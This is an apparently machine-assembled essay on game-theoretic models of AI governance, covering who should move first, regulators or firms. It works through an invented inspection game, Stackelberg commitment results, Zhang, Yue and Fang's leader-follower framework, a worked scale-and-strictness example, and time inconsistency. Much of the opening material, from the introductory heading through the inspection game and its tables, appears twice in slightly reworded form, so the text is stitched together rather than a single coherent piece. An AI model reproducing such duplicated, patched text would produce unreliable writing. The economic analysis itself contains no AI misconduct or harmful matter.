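# Who should move first in AI governance: regulator-led and firm-led arrangements as AI systems grow more capable

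## Regulators, firms and who moves first

AI governance is the mix of law, official oversight, technical standards and company policy that steers how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns content: which tests a developer has to run, what it has to disclose, which uses a state ought to forbid. There is also a question of order. A regulator can commit to rules and penalties before firms act, and firms then adapt to them. That is a regulator-led arrangement. Or firms can choose what to build and how safely, and a regulator then responds to what they did, which is a firm-led arrangement. (If the response never comes, "firm-led" is only a polite name for an absence of regulation.)

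The order matters because each side's choice depends on what the other has done or is expected to do. A firm has more reason to spend on safety if it expects an inspection, and a regulator has less reason to inspect if it has already seen good safety work. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can be used to work out when the order alone leaves the two parties better or worse off.

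### What each side wants, and what "leading" means

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023) describes AI firms and regulators in a way that most later models share. Firms want the largest return from commercialising the technology, while regulators want to limit the harm it may do and encourage innovation. The two sides share some interests. For example, neither gains from a costly inspection of a safe system. Because their aims are not completely opposed, the order in which they move can change the outcome for both. The order would not matter in a game where one side's gain was exactly the other's loss and the players could randomise.

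Someone who says that the regulator should lead may mean one of three things. The first is that it should move first, setting its policy before the firm chooses what to do. The second is that it should write the rules, deciding which acts are lawful and the penalties for breaking them. The third is that it should enforce the rules by inspecting firms, fining them and ordering products off the market. The same body need not do all three. An industry body can write a standard that a public agency enforces, and an agency with full enforcement powers can still move last if it acts only once a product is on sale.

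The models in this field treat penalties as fixed and show what changes when one side commits before the other. Choosing the penalties is a different problem, mechanism design, in which the leader picks the game rather than a move within it (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). So a finding that firms should move first in some setting does not support letting them write their own rules or police themselves.

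### The vocabulary

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own choice. This is the usual solution for games in which both sides move at once, or in which neither sees the other's move in time to react. Players may also randomise, for example by inspecting one shipment in three at random, which is called a mixed strategy.

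In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action x first. The follower observes x and picks the action y*(x) that maximises its own payoff. The leader chooses x to maximise its payoff from the pair (x, y*(x)), a strategy Zhang and colleagues call "the best response to the best response". The leader therefore considers both the direct effect of x and its effect through the follower's reaction, whereas a player in a simultaneous game takes the other player's action as fixed.

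A commitment is a choice that the other side can observe and believes to be final. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. A stated intention is not a commitment if the speaker would later gain by dropping it, because the other side will expect the speaker to do so.

Observing the first mover is just as hard when the follower is a regulator. Information asymmetry means that one side, usually the developer, knows something relevant that the other does not. One form is hidden knowledge, where outsiders don't know what a system is like. For example, a developer's private tests may have revealed a dangerous ability that no outsider has found. The other form is hidden action, where outsiders don't know what the developer does, such as whether it ran the tests it promised or skipped them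 to meet a launch date.

### An inspection game

The following illustrative game uses invented numbers. A firm is about to release an AI system. It can be Fast, doing little safety work, or Careful. A regulator can Inspect the release and penalise bad practice, or Trust the firm. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator trusts | Regulator inspects |
|---|---|---|
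| Firm goes Fast | 4, −5 | 0, −2 |
| Firm goes Careful | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The firm would most like to cut corners unnoticed, while the regulator would most like the firm to be careful without needing to be inspected. Inspection burdens both of them, even when the firm has done nothing wrong.

Suppose the firm moves first and the regulator sees its choice before responding. If the firm chooses Fast, the regulator does better by inspecting (−2) than by trusting (−5), and the firm gets 0. If the firm chooses Careful, the regulator does better by trusting (2) than by inspecting (1), and the firm gets 2. The firm can predict these responses, so it chooses Careful, the regulator trusts it, and each gets 2.

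If the regulator can't see the firm's move, no pair of definite choices is stable any more. The firm wants to go Fast when the regulator trusts it, but the regulator wants to inspect a Fast firm. Under inspection the firm wants to be Careful, and the regulator would rather trust a Careful firm than inspect it. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side randomizes so that the other does equally well with either choice. If the firm goes Fast with probability p, the regulator gets 2 − 7p on average from trusting and 1 − 3p from inspecting, which are equal at p = 1/4. If the regulator inspects with probability q, the firm gets 4 − 4q from going Fast and 2 − q from being Careful, which are equal at q = 2/3. The regulator's average payoff in this equilibrium is 0.25.

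The regulator can do better by committing first, even though it still cannot see the firm's move. If it commits to inspecting every release, the firm chooses Careful, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the regulator gets 1. This is wasteful because every inspection finds a careful firm. If the regulator instead commits to inspecting two thirds of the time, the firm is indifferent, and if it then chooses Careful, the regulator gets 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. Raising the inspection rate to 70% means the regulator need not rely on the firm choosing Careful when indifferent, since the firm then strictly prefers Careful, and the regulator still gets 1.3.

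| Order of moves | Outcome | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm leads, regulator sees its move | Careful, Trust | 2 | 2 |
| Firm's move hidden, no commitment | Fast 1/4 of the time, Inspect 2/3 of the time | 4/3 | 0.25 |
| Regulator commits to inspecting always | Careful, Inspect | 1 | 1 |
| Regulator commits to inspecting 2/3 of the time | Careful, Inspect 2/3 of the time | 4/3 | 4/3 |

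In this game, the regulator does best by letting the firm move first if it can see what the firm did, and by committing first if it can't. The firm also does better when the regulator can see its safety work, getting 2 instead of 4/3, so it would give up part of the difference to make that work visible.

The regulator inspects at the same two-thirds rate in the hidden game and under commitment, but under commitment it cannot cancel the inspections once the firm has gone Careful. It would want to cancel them then, since its payoff is 2 from trusting and 1 from inspecting. If the regulator has only announced an inspection rate, the firm knows about this temptation, and play returns to the equilibrium worth 0.25. To get 4/3, the regulator needs something that removes the temptation, such as a statutory inspection quota or a budget that it can spend only on inspections.

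### How far the lesson stretches

"Seeing what the firm did" has to mean seeing its actual move. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomising first and then revealing the result. If the firm could commit to going Fast in no more than a quarter of its releases, and the regulator knew this policy but never learned which releases were Fast, the regulator would have no reason to inspect. The firm would earn 2.5, and the regulator would earn 0.25, the same as it gets in the hidden game. Knowing a firm's general policy is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what it did in a particular case.

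In this example, a heavier fine benefits the regulator only if it can commit to an inspection rate. Suppose the fine lowers the firm's payoff from being caught from 0 to −4. In the hidden game, the firm still goes Fast a quarter of the time, because that share depends only on the regulator's payoffs, but the inspection rate drops from two thirds to two sevenths. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. The laboratory experiments cited in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) support it only in part. Higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders reacted to penalties more than the theory predicts. The paradox disappears when the regulator can commit. By binding itself to the new, lower rate, it keeps the firm Careful and gets 12/7 (about 1.7), up from 4/3 with the smaller fine.

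If the fine is too small, the comparison reverses and the firm-led arrangement works better. Suppose a firm caught choosing Fast still earns 1.5. If the firm moves first and the regulator sees its choice, the firm still chooses Careful, which earns it 2. If the regulator moves first, even a binding promise to inspect every firm fails, because when inspection is certain the firm earns 1.5 from Fast and only 1 from Careful. The firm-led arrangement can reward careful firms by not inspecting them, but blanket inspection removes that reward.

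The firm-led result also depends on the regulator preferring to inspect once it sees a Fast release. If its payoff from inspecting a Fast release drops from −2 to −6, perhaps because pulling a widely used system does more damage than leaving it alone, the regulator will look away. The firm will then go Fast, and the regulator will get −5 even though it sees the firm's move perfectly. Committing to inspect two thirds of the time still yields 4/3, because the firm stays Careful and the regulator never has to inspect a Fast release. I think the most important qualification to the simple lesson is that a regulator that moves second must want to respond to the firm's move as well as see it.

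## Regulators, firms and who moves first

AI governance is the mix of law, official oversight, technical standards and company policy that steers how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns content: which tests a developer has to run, what it has to disclose, which uses a state ought to forbid. There is also a question of order. A regulator can commit to rules and penalties before firms act, and firms then adapt to them. That is a regulator-led arrangement. Or firms can choose what to build and how safely, and a regulator then responds to what they did, which is a firm-led arrangement. (If the response never comes, "firm-led" is only a polite name for an absence of regulation.)

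The order of moves matters because each side's choice depends on what the other has done or is expected to do. A firm has more reason to spend on safety if it expects an inspection, and a regulator has less reason to inspect if it has already seen good safety work. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can be used to work out when the order alone leaves the two parties better or worse off.

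### What each side wants, and what "leading" means

In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023), AI firms want the largest return from commercialising the technology, while regulators want to limit the harm it may do and encourage innovation. The order in which they move can change the outcome for both because they share some interests. For example, neither gains from a costly inspection of a system that was safe anyway. If one side's gain were exactly the other's loss, the order would not matter once the players could randomise.

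Someone who says that the regulator should lead may mean that it should move first, fixing its course before the firm chooses. They may instead mean that it should write the rules, deciding which acts are lawful and what the penalties are for a breach, or that it should enforce them by inspecting, fining and ordering products off the market. The same body doesn't have to fill all three roles. An industry body can write a standard that a public agency enforces, and an agency with full enforcement powers can still move last if it acts only once a product is on sale.

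The models in this field are about what changes when one side commits before the other. Writing the rules is a different problem, which economists call mechanism design. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes it as the case where the leader chooses the game itself rather than a move within it. So a finding that firms should move first in some setting does not support letting firms write their own rules or police themselves.

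### The vocabulary

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing only its own choice. This is the usual solution for games in which both sides move at once, or in which neither sees the other's move in time to react. Players may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. For example, a regulator might inspect each release with a probability of one in three.

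In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action first, and the follower observes it and responds. If the leader chooses x, the follower picks y*(x), the action that maximises its own payoff given x. Anticipating this, the leader picks the x that maximises its own payoff from the pair (x, y*(x)). The leader therefore considers both the direct effect of its choice and the effect through the follower's response, whereas a player in a simultaneous game takes the other's action as fixed. Zhang and colleagues call the leader's strategy "the best response to the best response".

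A commitment is a choice that the other side can observe and believes to be final. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. A stated intention is not a commitment if the speaker would later gain by dropping it, because the other side will expect the speaker to do so.

Observation can be just as hard when the regulator is the follower. Information asymmetry means that one side, usually the developer, knows something relevant that the other does not. In one form, hidden knowledge, the regulator does not know what a system is like. A developer's private tests, for example, may have revealed a dangerous ability that no outsider has found. In the other form, hidden action, the regulator does not know what the developer does, such as whether it ran the tests it promised or skipped them to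 meet a launch date.

### An inspection game

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. A firm about to release an AI system can choose Fast, with little safety work, or Careful. A regulator can Inspect the release and penalise bad practice, or Trust the firm. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator trusts | Regulator inspects |
|---|---|---|
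| Firm goes Fast | 4, −5 | 0, −2 |
| Firm goes Careful | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The firm would most like to cut corners unnoticed, while the regulator would most like the firm to be careful without needing to be inspected. Inspecting a firm that has done nothing wrong leaves both worse off.

Suppose the firm moves first and the regulator sees its choice. If the firm chooses Fast, the regulator prefers inspecting (−2) to trusting (−5), and the firm gets 0. If the firm chooses Careful, the regulator prefers trusting (2) to inspecting (1), and the firm gets 2. The firm can work this out in advance, so it chooses Careful, the regulator trusts it, and each gets 2.

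If the regulator can't see the firm's move, no pair of definite choices is stable any more. When the regulator trusts the firm, the firm prefers to go Fast, which gives the regulator a reason to inspect. Inspection makes the firm prefer to be Careful, and then the regulator does better by trusting it. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, with each side randomizing so that the other is indifferent between its two choices. If the firm goes Fast with probability p, the regulator gets 2 − 7p from trusting and 1 − 3p from inspecting, which are equal at p = 1/4. If the regulator inspects with probability q, the firm gets 4 − 4q from going Fast and 2 − q from being Careful, which are equal at q = 2/3. So the firm goes Fast a quarter of the time, the regulator inspects two thirds of the time, and the regulator's average payoff is 0.25.

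The regulator can do better by committing first, even though it still cannot see the firm's move. If it commits to inspecting every release, the firm chooses Careful, which gives it 1 rather than 0, and the regulator gets 1. This is wasteful because every inspection finds a careful firm. If the regulator instead commits to inspecting two thirds of the time, the firm is indifferent, and if it then chooses Careful, the regulator gets 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. The regulator loses little by not relying on the firm to break the tie this way, since at an inspection rate of 70% the firm strictly prefers Careful and the regulator still gets 1.3.

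| Order of moves | Outcome | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm leads, regulator sees its move | Careful, Trust | 2 | 2 |
| Firm's move hidden, no commitment | Fast 1/4 of the time, Inspect 2/3 of the time | 4/3 | 0.25 |
| Regulator commits to inspecting always | Careful, Inspect | 1 | 1 |
| Regulator commits to inspecting 2/3 of the time | Careful, Inspect 2/3 of the time | 4/3 | 4/3 |

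In this game, the regulator does best by letting the firm move first if it can see what the firm did, and by committing first if it can't. The firm gets 2 when the regulator can see its safety work and 4/3 when the regulator can't, so it would give up some of the difference to make that work visible.

The inspection rate is two thirds both in the hidden game and under commitment, but commitment stops the regulator from cancelling inspections when it expects the firm to be Careful. It would want to cancel them, since its payoff against a Careful firm is 2 if it trusts and 1 if it inspects. If the regulator has only announced an inspection rate, the firm knows about this temptation, and play returns to the equilibrium in which the regulator gets 0.25. To get 4/3, the regulator needs something that removes the temptation, such as a statutory inspection quota or a budget that it can spend only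 on inspections.

### How far the lesson stretches

"Seeing what the firm did" has to mean seeing its actual move, not just knowing its general policy. Conitzer distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy from randomising first and then letting the other side see the result. If the firm could commit to going Fast in a quarter of its releases, and the regulator knew this but never learned which ones, the regulator would do equally well by inspecting or trusting. If it then chose Trust, the firm would get 2.5 and the regulator 0.25, the same as the regulator gets in the hidden game.

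The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a heavier fine lowers the firm's payoff from being caught from 0 to −4. In the hidden game the firm still goes Fast a quarter of the time, because that share depends only on the regulator's payoffs, but the inspection rate drops from two thirds to two sevenths. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. The laboratory experiments that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews support it only partly. Higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders reacted to penalties more than the theory predicts. A regulator that can commit avoids the paradox by binding itself to the new, lower inspection rate, which keeps the firm Careful and raises the regulator's payoff from 4/3 to 12/7, or about 1.7.

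When the fine is too small, by contrast, the firm is careful if it moves first but not if the regulator does. Suppose a firm caught choosing Fast keeps a payoff of 1.5. If the firm moves first and the regulator can see its choice, it still chooses Careful, which gets it 2. If the regulator moves first, even a binding promise to inspect everyone fails, because a firm that is certain to be inspected gets 1.5 from Fast and only 1 from Careful. A regulator that moves second can reward a careful firm by not inspecting it, and inspecting everyone removes that reward.

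Probably the most important qualification is that the firm-led result depends on the regulator preferring to inspect once it sees a Fast release. Suppose its payoff in that cell is −6 instead of −2, perhaps because pulling a widely used system does more damage than leaving it alone. The regulator will then choose not to inspect, so the firm will go Fast and the regulator will get −5, even though it observes the firm's choice perfectly. Committing to inspect two thirds of the time still yields 4/3, because the firm stays Careful and the regulator never has to inspect a Fast release.

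Data deletion in AI has the same structure. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an operator that must remove people's personal data from a trained model on request. Thorough removal reduces the model's accuracy, so the operator is tempted to do it half-heartedly. This is a case of hidden action, because the auditor cannot observe how thorough the removal was. The auditor can only run statistical tests, which sometimes miss violations, and impose a fine and a corrective deletion if the operator fails. The paper compares undisclosed auditing, where both sides choose at the same time, with disclosed auditing, where the auditor commits to an inspection intensity first. It proves that disclosed auditing is more cost-effective, and in simulations on real data both sides did better under it. Compared with an existing benchmark, disclosed auditing raised the auditor's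 payoff by up to 2,549% and the operator's by up to 75%. Percentages as large as the first usually reflect a small starting value (the step from 0.25 to 4/3 above is already a 433% increase), so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

### What the power to commit is worth

The regulator's gain from committing is an example of a general result. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in a finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the version where both players move simultaneously. If the follower is indifferent between actions, the leader's payoff may be a range, and the theorem compares ranges. As Conitzer explains, the leader can always commit to its equilibrium mix, and every action the follower was using is still a best response. The leader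 can then usually adjust the mix slightly so that the follower strictly prefers whichever of those actions is best for the leader, as the regulator did with the 70% inspection rate.

The gains can be large. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) gives an example in which the leader commits to its own equilibrium strategy, an even mix of two actions, and its payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.5. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader has an action that beats the alternative whatever the follower does, yet still gains by committing to play it only half the time. But the leader must be able to randomise. As Conitzer points out, nobody should commit to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors, and in the inspection game a regulator that could only commit to Trust would get −5.

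Two limits of these results matter for AI policy. First, von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold in games with three or more players, which is a problem for a regulator facing several developers who watch one another. Second, the theorem compares leading with moving simultaneously, not with following, so it gives no reason to think that each side prefers to lead. In the inspection game, for example, the regulator gets 2 as a follower with a clear view and at most 4/3 as a leader.

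*Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. One player can cooperate or grab, and the other can cooperate or play safe. If the potential grabber moves first, both cooperate and get 40 each. If the other player moves first, it plays safe because it foresees the grab, and each gets 20. Both players therefore prefer that the potential grabber move first. Players in other games may disagree about the order. In the abstract of a talk, von Stengel describes a basic economic model in which the players either both want to move first or both want to move second.

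The theorem does not determine who leads. Leonardos and Melolidakis review attempts to derive the order of play from the game itself and find that none has conclusively settled the question. They note, however, that when a particular order leaves both sides better off than any Nash equilibrium, both have a strong incentive to adopt it. For AI, Zhang and colleagues propose assigning the lead according to a system's capability and the domain in which it operates.

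## The leader-follower framework of Zhang, Yue and Fang

The idea of assigning the lead by capability and domain comes from a theoretical paper dated November 2022 and put online in May 2023, the year before the EU adopted its AI Act. Zhang and colleagues model the relationship between an AI firm and a regulator as a Stackelberg game but leave open which of them leads. They treat that choice as a policy decision and suggest how to make it.

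### Two nested problems

The firm chooses a course of action, π, to maximize its objective, J, which represents what it earns from its technology. The regulator chooses a policy (called r here) to minimize its loss, L. J and L each depend on both choices.

The paper describes an AI system's performance along six dimensions instead of giving it a single score. This makes sense because improving a system on one dimension can make it worse on another. In *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out that training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make it leak more private information. A regulator that cares about both robustness and privacy has to decide how much leakage to accept for a given gain in robustness, and with six dimensions it has to make many such decisions.

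When the firm leads, it solves this problem:

maximise J(π, r*(π)) over π, where r*(π) is the policy r that minimises L(π, r).

When the regulator leads, the roles swap:

minimise L(π*(r), r) over r, where π*(r) is the action π that maximises J(π, r).

Each arrangement is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. A leading regulator has to solve the firm's whole problem for each policy it considers, to work out what the firm would do under that policy. A following regulator has an easier job, because it sees what the firm did and solves its own problem once.

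### Choosing the leader by domain and by capability

Zhang and colleagues put firms in the lead in civil domains and regulators in the lead in safety-critical and military ones. The argument for firms is that commercial products change quickly and most of their mistakes are small enough to correct afterwards, so the main risk of setting rules early is banning useful products that nobody has built yet. Regulators lead in areas such as medicine and weapons because the first failure may kill people, and a later response would come too late to help them.

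Zhang, Yue and Fang also suggest capability as a basis for the choice. Firms lead while systems are weak, and the regulator takes over once systems pass some threshold. Again, the reasoning is that a weak system can do only limited damage before somebody responds, while a strong enough one might do irreversible damage.

Two kinds of domain and two levels of capability give four combinations. The paper mentions them but does not work through them, and in two of them the criteria conflict.

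| | Civil use | Safety-critical or military use |
|---|---|---|
| Capability below the threshold | Both criteria favour the firm | Domain favours the regulator, capability favours the firm |
| Capability above the threshold | Domain favours the firm, capability favours the regulator | Both criteria favour the regulator |

A small program that sets the dose on an infusion pump belongs in the top right cell, because it has almost no capability but a wrong dose can kill a patient. A very capable general-purpose model that a company uses to draft letters belongs in the bottom left. That use is harmless, but the model may also be able to find security holes in other people's software. The disagreement in that cell is hard to avoid, because a model's capability stays the same across uses while its domain depends on the use. A general-purpose model has many uses at once, so applying the domain criterion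 can give different leaders for the same model.

If the two criteria conflict, the regulator could lead whenever either one calls for it. This is cautious, but it means writing rules in advance for every minor program in a hospital, including those that could not hurt anyone. Alternatively, since domain and capability presumably both stand in for the harm a system can do before anyone corrects it, a single measure of that harm could replace them. This would put the pump and the general-purpose model on the same scale and remove the conflict.

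### What the framework leaves out

The framework is closer to a template than to a finished model. Zhang, Yue and Fang leave the payoff functions J and L unspecified, so the framework can't be used to solve an example. They also set no capability threshold, and they announce a case study of automated driving but leave it to future work. Their assignment of leaders to domains is therefore a plausible judgement rather than a mathematical result, and a reader who disagreed could reverse it without changing any of the equations.

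Zhang and colleagues wrongly believed that theirs was the first work to use game theory to analyse and structure AI governance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had already used evolutionary game theory, which tracks how strategies spread as players copy successful ones, to study when regulating an AI race improves welfare.

The 2021 survey comes closer still, since it explicitly describes the governance of machine learning as a leader-follower game. In its hypothetical example, a regulator first limits how much a trained model may reveal about any individual in its data and caps the disparity between groups in the model's decisions at 10%. A company that wants such a model chooses its own specifications and has two builders compete for the job without seeing each other's work. The company accepts one of the models, and the regulator tests it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues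 suggest fines that grow with the gap between the privacy the regulator required and the privacy the model achieved, or tax breaks for a model that is certifiably fairer. The game then repeats, and the regulator can revise its limits based on what happened.

In this version the regulator moves both first and last, which is closer to how agencies work than a game with a single leader. According to the survey, a Stackelberg game does not fit moves that no one observes, as when a company builds a model without knowing what regulation is coming. The survey leaves the payoffs unspecified too, and lists formalising the game as future work. Zhang and colleagues' contribution seems to be the choice of leader and the suggestion that the leader should change with domain and capability.

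### A worked version

A simple example with the missing details filled in can show whether a threshold appears. The numbers and functions below are invented for illustration and come from none of these papers.

A firm chooses the scale x at which it releases a system, and a regulator chooses the strictness s of its rules. The firm earns 6x − x²/2 − sx. The first two terms are its profit without regulation, which grows more slowly as scale increases, and the last is the burden of the rules, which is s per unit of scale. The regulator's loss is x(h − s) + s²/2. Each unit of scale causes harm h, of which the rules remove s, and running the regime adds s²/2 to the loss. The harm h lies between 3 and 12. Below 3, a regulator that moves first would choose to remove more harm per unit than the system causes, and above 12, the formula for scale gives a negative value.

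If the firm leads, it chooses x first, and the regulator's best response is s = x, because an extra unit of strictness removes x of harm and costs s. The firm foresees this, so it maximises 6x − x²/2 − x² and picks x = 2. The regulator responds with s = 2, and its loss is 2h − 2.

When the regulator leads, the firm's best response to s is x = 6 − s. The regulator therefore minimises (6 − s)(h − s) + s²/2, which gives s = (6 + h)/3. The firm responds with x = (12 − h)/3, and the regulator's loss is 6h − (6 + h)²/6.

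If the firm leads and no response ever comes, s is zero. The firm releases at x = 6 and the loss is 6h.

| Harm per unit, h | Loss if the firm leads (x = 2, s = 2) | Choices if the regulator leads | Loss if the regulator leads | Loss with no response (x = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | s = 3, x = 3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 6 | 10 | s = 4, x = 2 | 12 | 36 |
| 9 | 16 | s = 5, x = 1 | 16.5 | 54 |
| 11 | 20 | s = 5.67, x = 0.33 | 17.8 | 66 |

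The regulator prefers to follow until h reaches about 9.46, and to lead above that. (The two losses are equal when h² − 12h + 24 = 0, and only the larger solution, 6 + √12, falls within the range.) So a threshold of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe can arise from the payoffs without being assumed.

The row for h = 6 helps to explain why the regulator can do better by following. Scale is 2 under either order, but the regulator needs a strictness of 4 when it leads and only 2 when it follows. A leading firm knows that each extra unit of scale will bring stricter rules for all its existing units, so the regulator can hold it back with less strictness than if the rules were fixed in advance. But the following regulator's response, s = x, does not depend on h, so the firm releases at the same scale however harmful the system is. A leading regulator can push scale below 2, and when h is large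 enough this is worth the extra strictness.

The firm always prefers to lead here. It earns 6 as the leader, while as the follower it earns 4.5 when h is 3 and less as h rises. The regulator also wants the firm to lead when h is below the threshold, so the two disagree about the order only above it, where the harm is greatest.

### How far the threshold moves

The threshold of 9.46 is specific to this example. It rises to 10.24 if the regulator's cost of strictness doubles and falls to 8.68 if that cost halves. The firm's income matters more. If the firm earns a instead of 6 on each unit before its other costs, the threshold is a(1 + 1/√3), or about 1.58a, so a system with twice the commercial value has to be twice as harmful before the regulator does better by leading.

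This is a problem for a threshold based on capability alone. Greater capability usually makes a system both more profitable and more dangerous. If the two grow in step, the regulator in this example never reaches the point where the leader should change. A change of leader would be justified if harm grew faster than commercial value, which a measure such as training compute can't show by itself.

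The example also shows how much the case for firm leadership depends on the regulator's response. At h = 9, the firm-led arrangement gives a loss of 16 if the regulator responds and 54 if it does not. The firm's character is the same in both cases, but expecting rules to follow leads it to build at a scale of 2 instead of 6.

In a more realistic intermediate case, the firm correctly believes that the regulator will respond with probability q, and releases at x = 6/(1 + 2q). At q = 0.9 the threshold already drops from 9.46 to 8.30. Once q falls below three quarters, the regulator does better by leading at every level of harm, provided that firms believe its rule. A regulator that expects to be short of staff, legal powers or political backing when it has to respond therefore has a reason to commit early, even for fairly harmless systems.

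The firm earns 18 if no response comes and 6 if one does, so it would pay up to 12 to prevent a response. The model does not include lobbying, but these payoffs would give a firm a motive to lobby.

### Incentives and repeated play

Zhang and colleagues sketch two extensions. One is an incentive game, in which the leader offers the follower a reward or penalty that depends on what the follower does. They assign the incentives to the regulator in the text but to π, the firm's variable, in the notation, so anyone solving the problem would first have to decide which they meant.

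If they meant the regulator, it has much more power than in the basic game. In the worked example, the regulator had to choose one level of strictness whatever the firm did. If it could instead commit to a schedule, with no burden on a firm that releases nothing and a ruinous burden on a firm that releases anything, the firm would release nothing. The regulator would never have to carry out the threat, and its loss would be zero, even at h = 3.

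This is partly a weakness of the example, whose loss function counts harm and administrative cost but no benefit to the public. The regulators in the framework also want innovation, so their loss function should include it. But the same problem can arise in incentive games generally. A leader who can shape the follower's payoffs is close to designing the game, and the outcome then depends on whether the leader's objective is the right one.

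The other extension is a Stackelberg Markov decision process, which allows for repeated play. At each step of a Markov decision process, a player acts and receives a reward, and the next state of the world depends, with some randomness, on the current state and the action. In the Stackelberg version, the leader commits to a rule that covers every state, and the follower then plans its best long-run response. For AI, the state might include how capable the systems in use are and how many businesses depend on them.

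Modelling the interaction over time suits the subject better than modelling a single round, since regulators and developers deal with each other for years. But it requires quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much a given amount of safety work today changes the systems of two years from now. The leader must also commit to a rule for the whole future, including states that it would rather handle differently when they arrive.

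### Not foreseeing and not seeing

People who want firms to move first and people who want regulators to move first often both argue that regulators don't understand the technology. Both groups can be right, because a regulator may be ignorant before a system exists or after it does, and these two kinds of ignorance have opposite effects on who should lead.

In the standard model described in *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024), the leader must know the whole game, including the follower's payoffs. The follower need only know its own payoffs and be able to observe the leader's action. In the worked example, a regulator that moves first needs to know that the firm earns 6x − x²/2. If it moves second, it must be able to observe x but doesn't need to know anything about the firm's business.

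A regulator that can't foresee what firms will build is therefore badly placed to lead. Suppose it knows only that the 6 in the firm's profit will turn out to be either 4 or 8, with equal chances, while the firm knows which. If the regulator leads, it must choose one level of strictness for both cases. When h is 10, its best choice is s = 4.5, which is too lenient for the larger market. In the smaller market, the regulator pays for a strict regime that drives the firm out altogether. If the regulator follows, it can match its response to the scale it sees. The threshold rises from 9.46 to about 14, so the regulator should let the firm go first over a much wider range of harms.

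A regulator will struggle to follow effectively if it can't see what firms have built. With x hidden, it cannot make s depend on x, so the firm loses its reason to hold back. The two sides then in effect move simultaneously, and the Nash equilibrium is x = s = 3, with a loss of 3h − 4.5. Committing first reduces the loss by (h − 3)²/6, which is positive for any h above 3. At h = 9, the loss falls from 22.5 to 16.5. Like the inspection game, this result favours a standing rule, provided the regulator can enforce it without measuring every release, for example by random inspection.

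AI regulators are probably ignorant in both ways. They could not have predicted most of the systems now on sale, and they often can't tell what a developer's unreleased models can do. But a regulator can lead on one matter and follow on another. It can commit early to a rule that makes developers report what they have built, which requires little foresight, and then read the reports before deciding how strict to be about the systems. In the example, when h = 9, being able to see x and follow cuts the regulator's loss from 22.5 to 16, slightly less than the 16.5 it would lose by setting a perfectly informed rule in advance.

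One serious objection to letting lack of foresight decide the matter is that the calculation above averages over only two known possibilities. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes a deeper uncertainty, in which the regulator can't say what industry will learn or how fast, and finds that without a hard quota the worst case can be unboundedly bad. A regulator that worries more about the worst case than the average may want a firm limit because it can't foresee what is coming.

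### The regulator that wants to relax

A standing rule helps only if firms believe it will stay in force. Economists have studied this problem since Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that even a well-informed government that wants what is best for the public can have reason to abandon its own best plan.

One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government could commit never to protect houses there, people would build elsewhere. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams and levees, so people build. An AI regulator that threatens to withdraw unsafe systems may face a similar problem once thousands of businesses depend on one, and a firm that expects this has a reason to spread its product quickly.

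A policy that takes effect tomorrow influences what people do today, because they expect it. By tomorrow, those decisions can no longer be changed, so a government that chooses its policy afresh ignores that part of the policy's effect. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even when the government looks ahead correctly at every stage. Nothing makes its successors take account of how expectations about them shaped earlier decisions.

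The worked example has this structure. Before the firm acts, an increase in strictness has two effects on the regulator's loss. It changes the cost of the regime and the harm from existing units by s − x in total, and it discourages the firm from adding scale, which lowers the loss by a further h − s. After the firm has acted, only the first effect remains. At h = 11, the regulator's best rule is s = 5.67, and the firm responds with a scale of a third. The regulator would then like to cut s to a third as well, which would lower its loss from 17.8 to 3.6. If the firm expects this, it ignores the announced rule and releases at a scale of 2, leaving the regulator with a loss of 20, the same as if it had announced nothing.

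The gap between the rule the regulator announces and the one it would later prefer is (2h − 6)/3, which is zero when h is 3 and grows as h rises. The regulator is therefore most tempted to relax its rule for the most harmful systems, which are also the ones for which leading is most valuable. So a capability threshold above which the regulator leads is not enough, because the regulator also needs some way to commit itself to the rule it announces.

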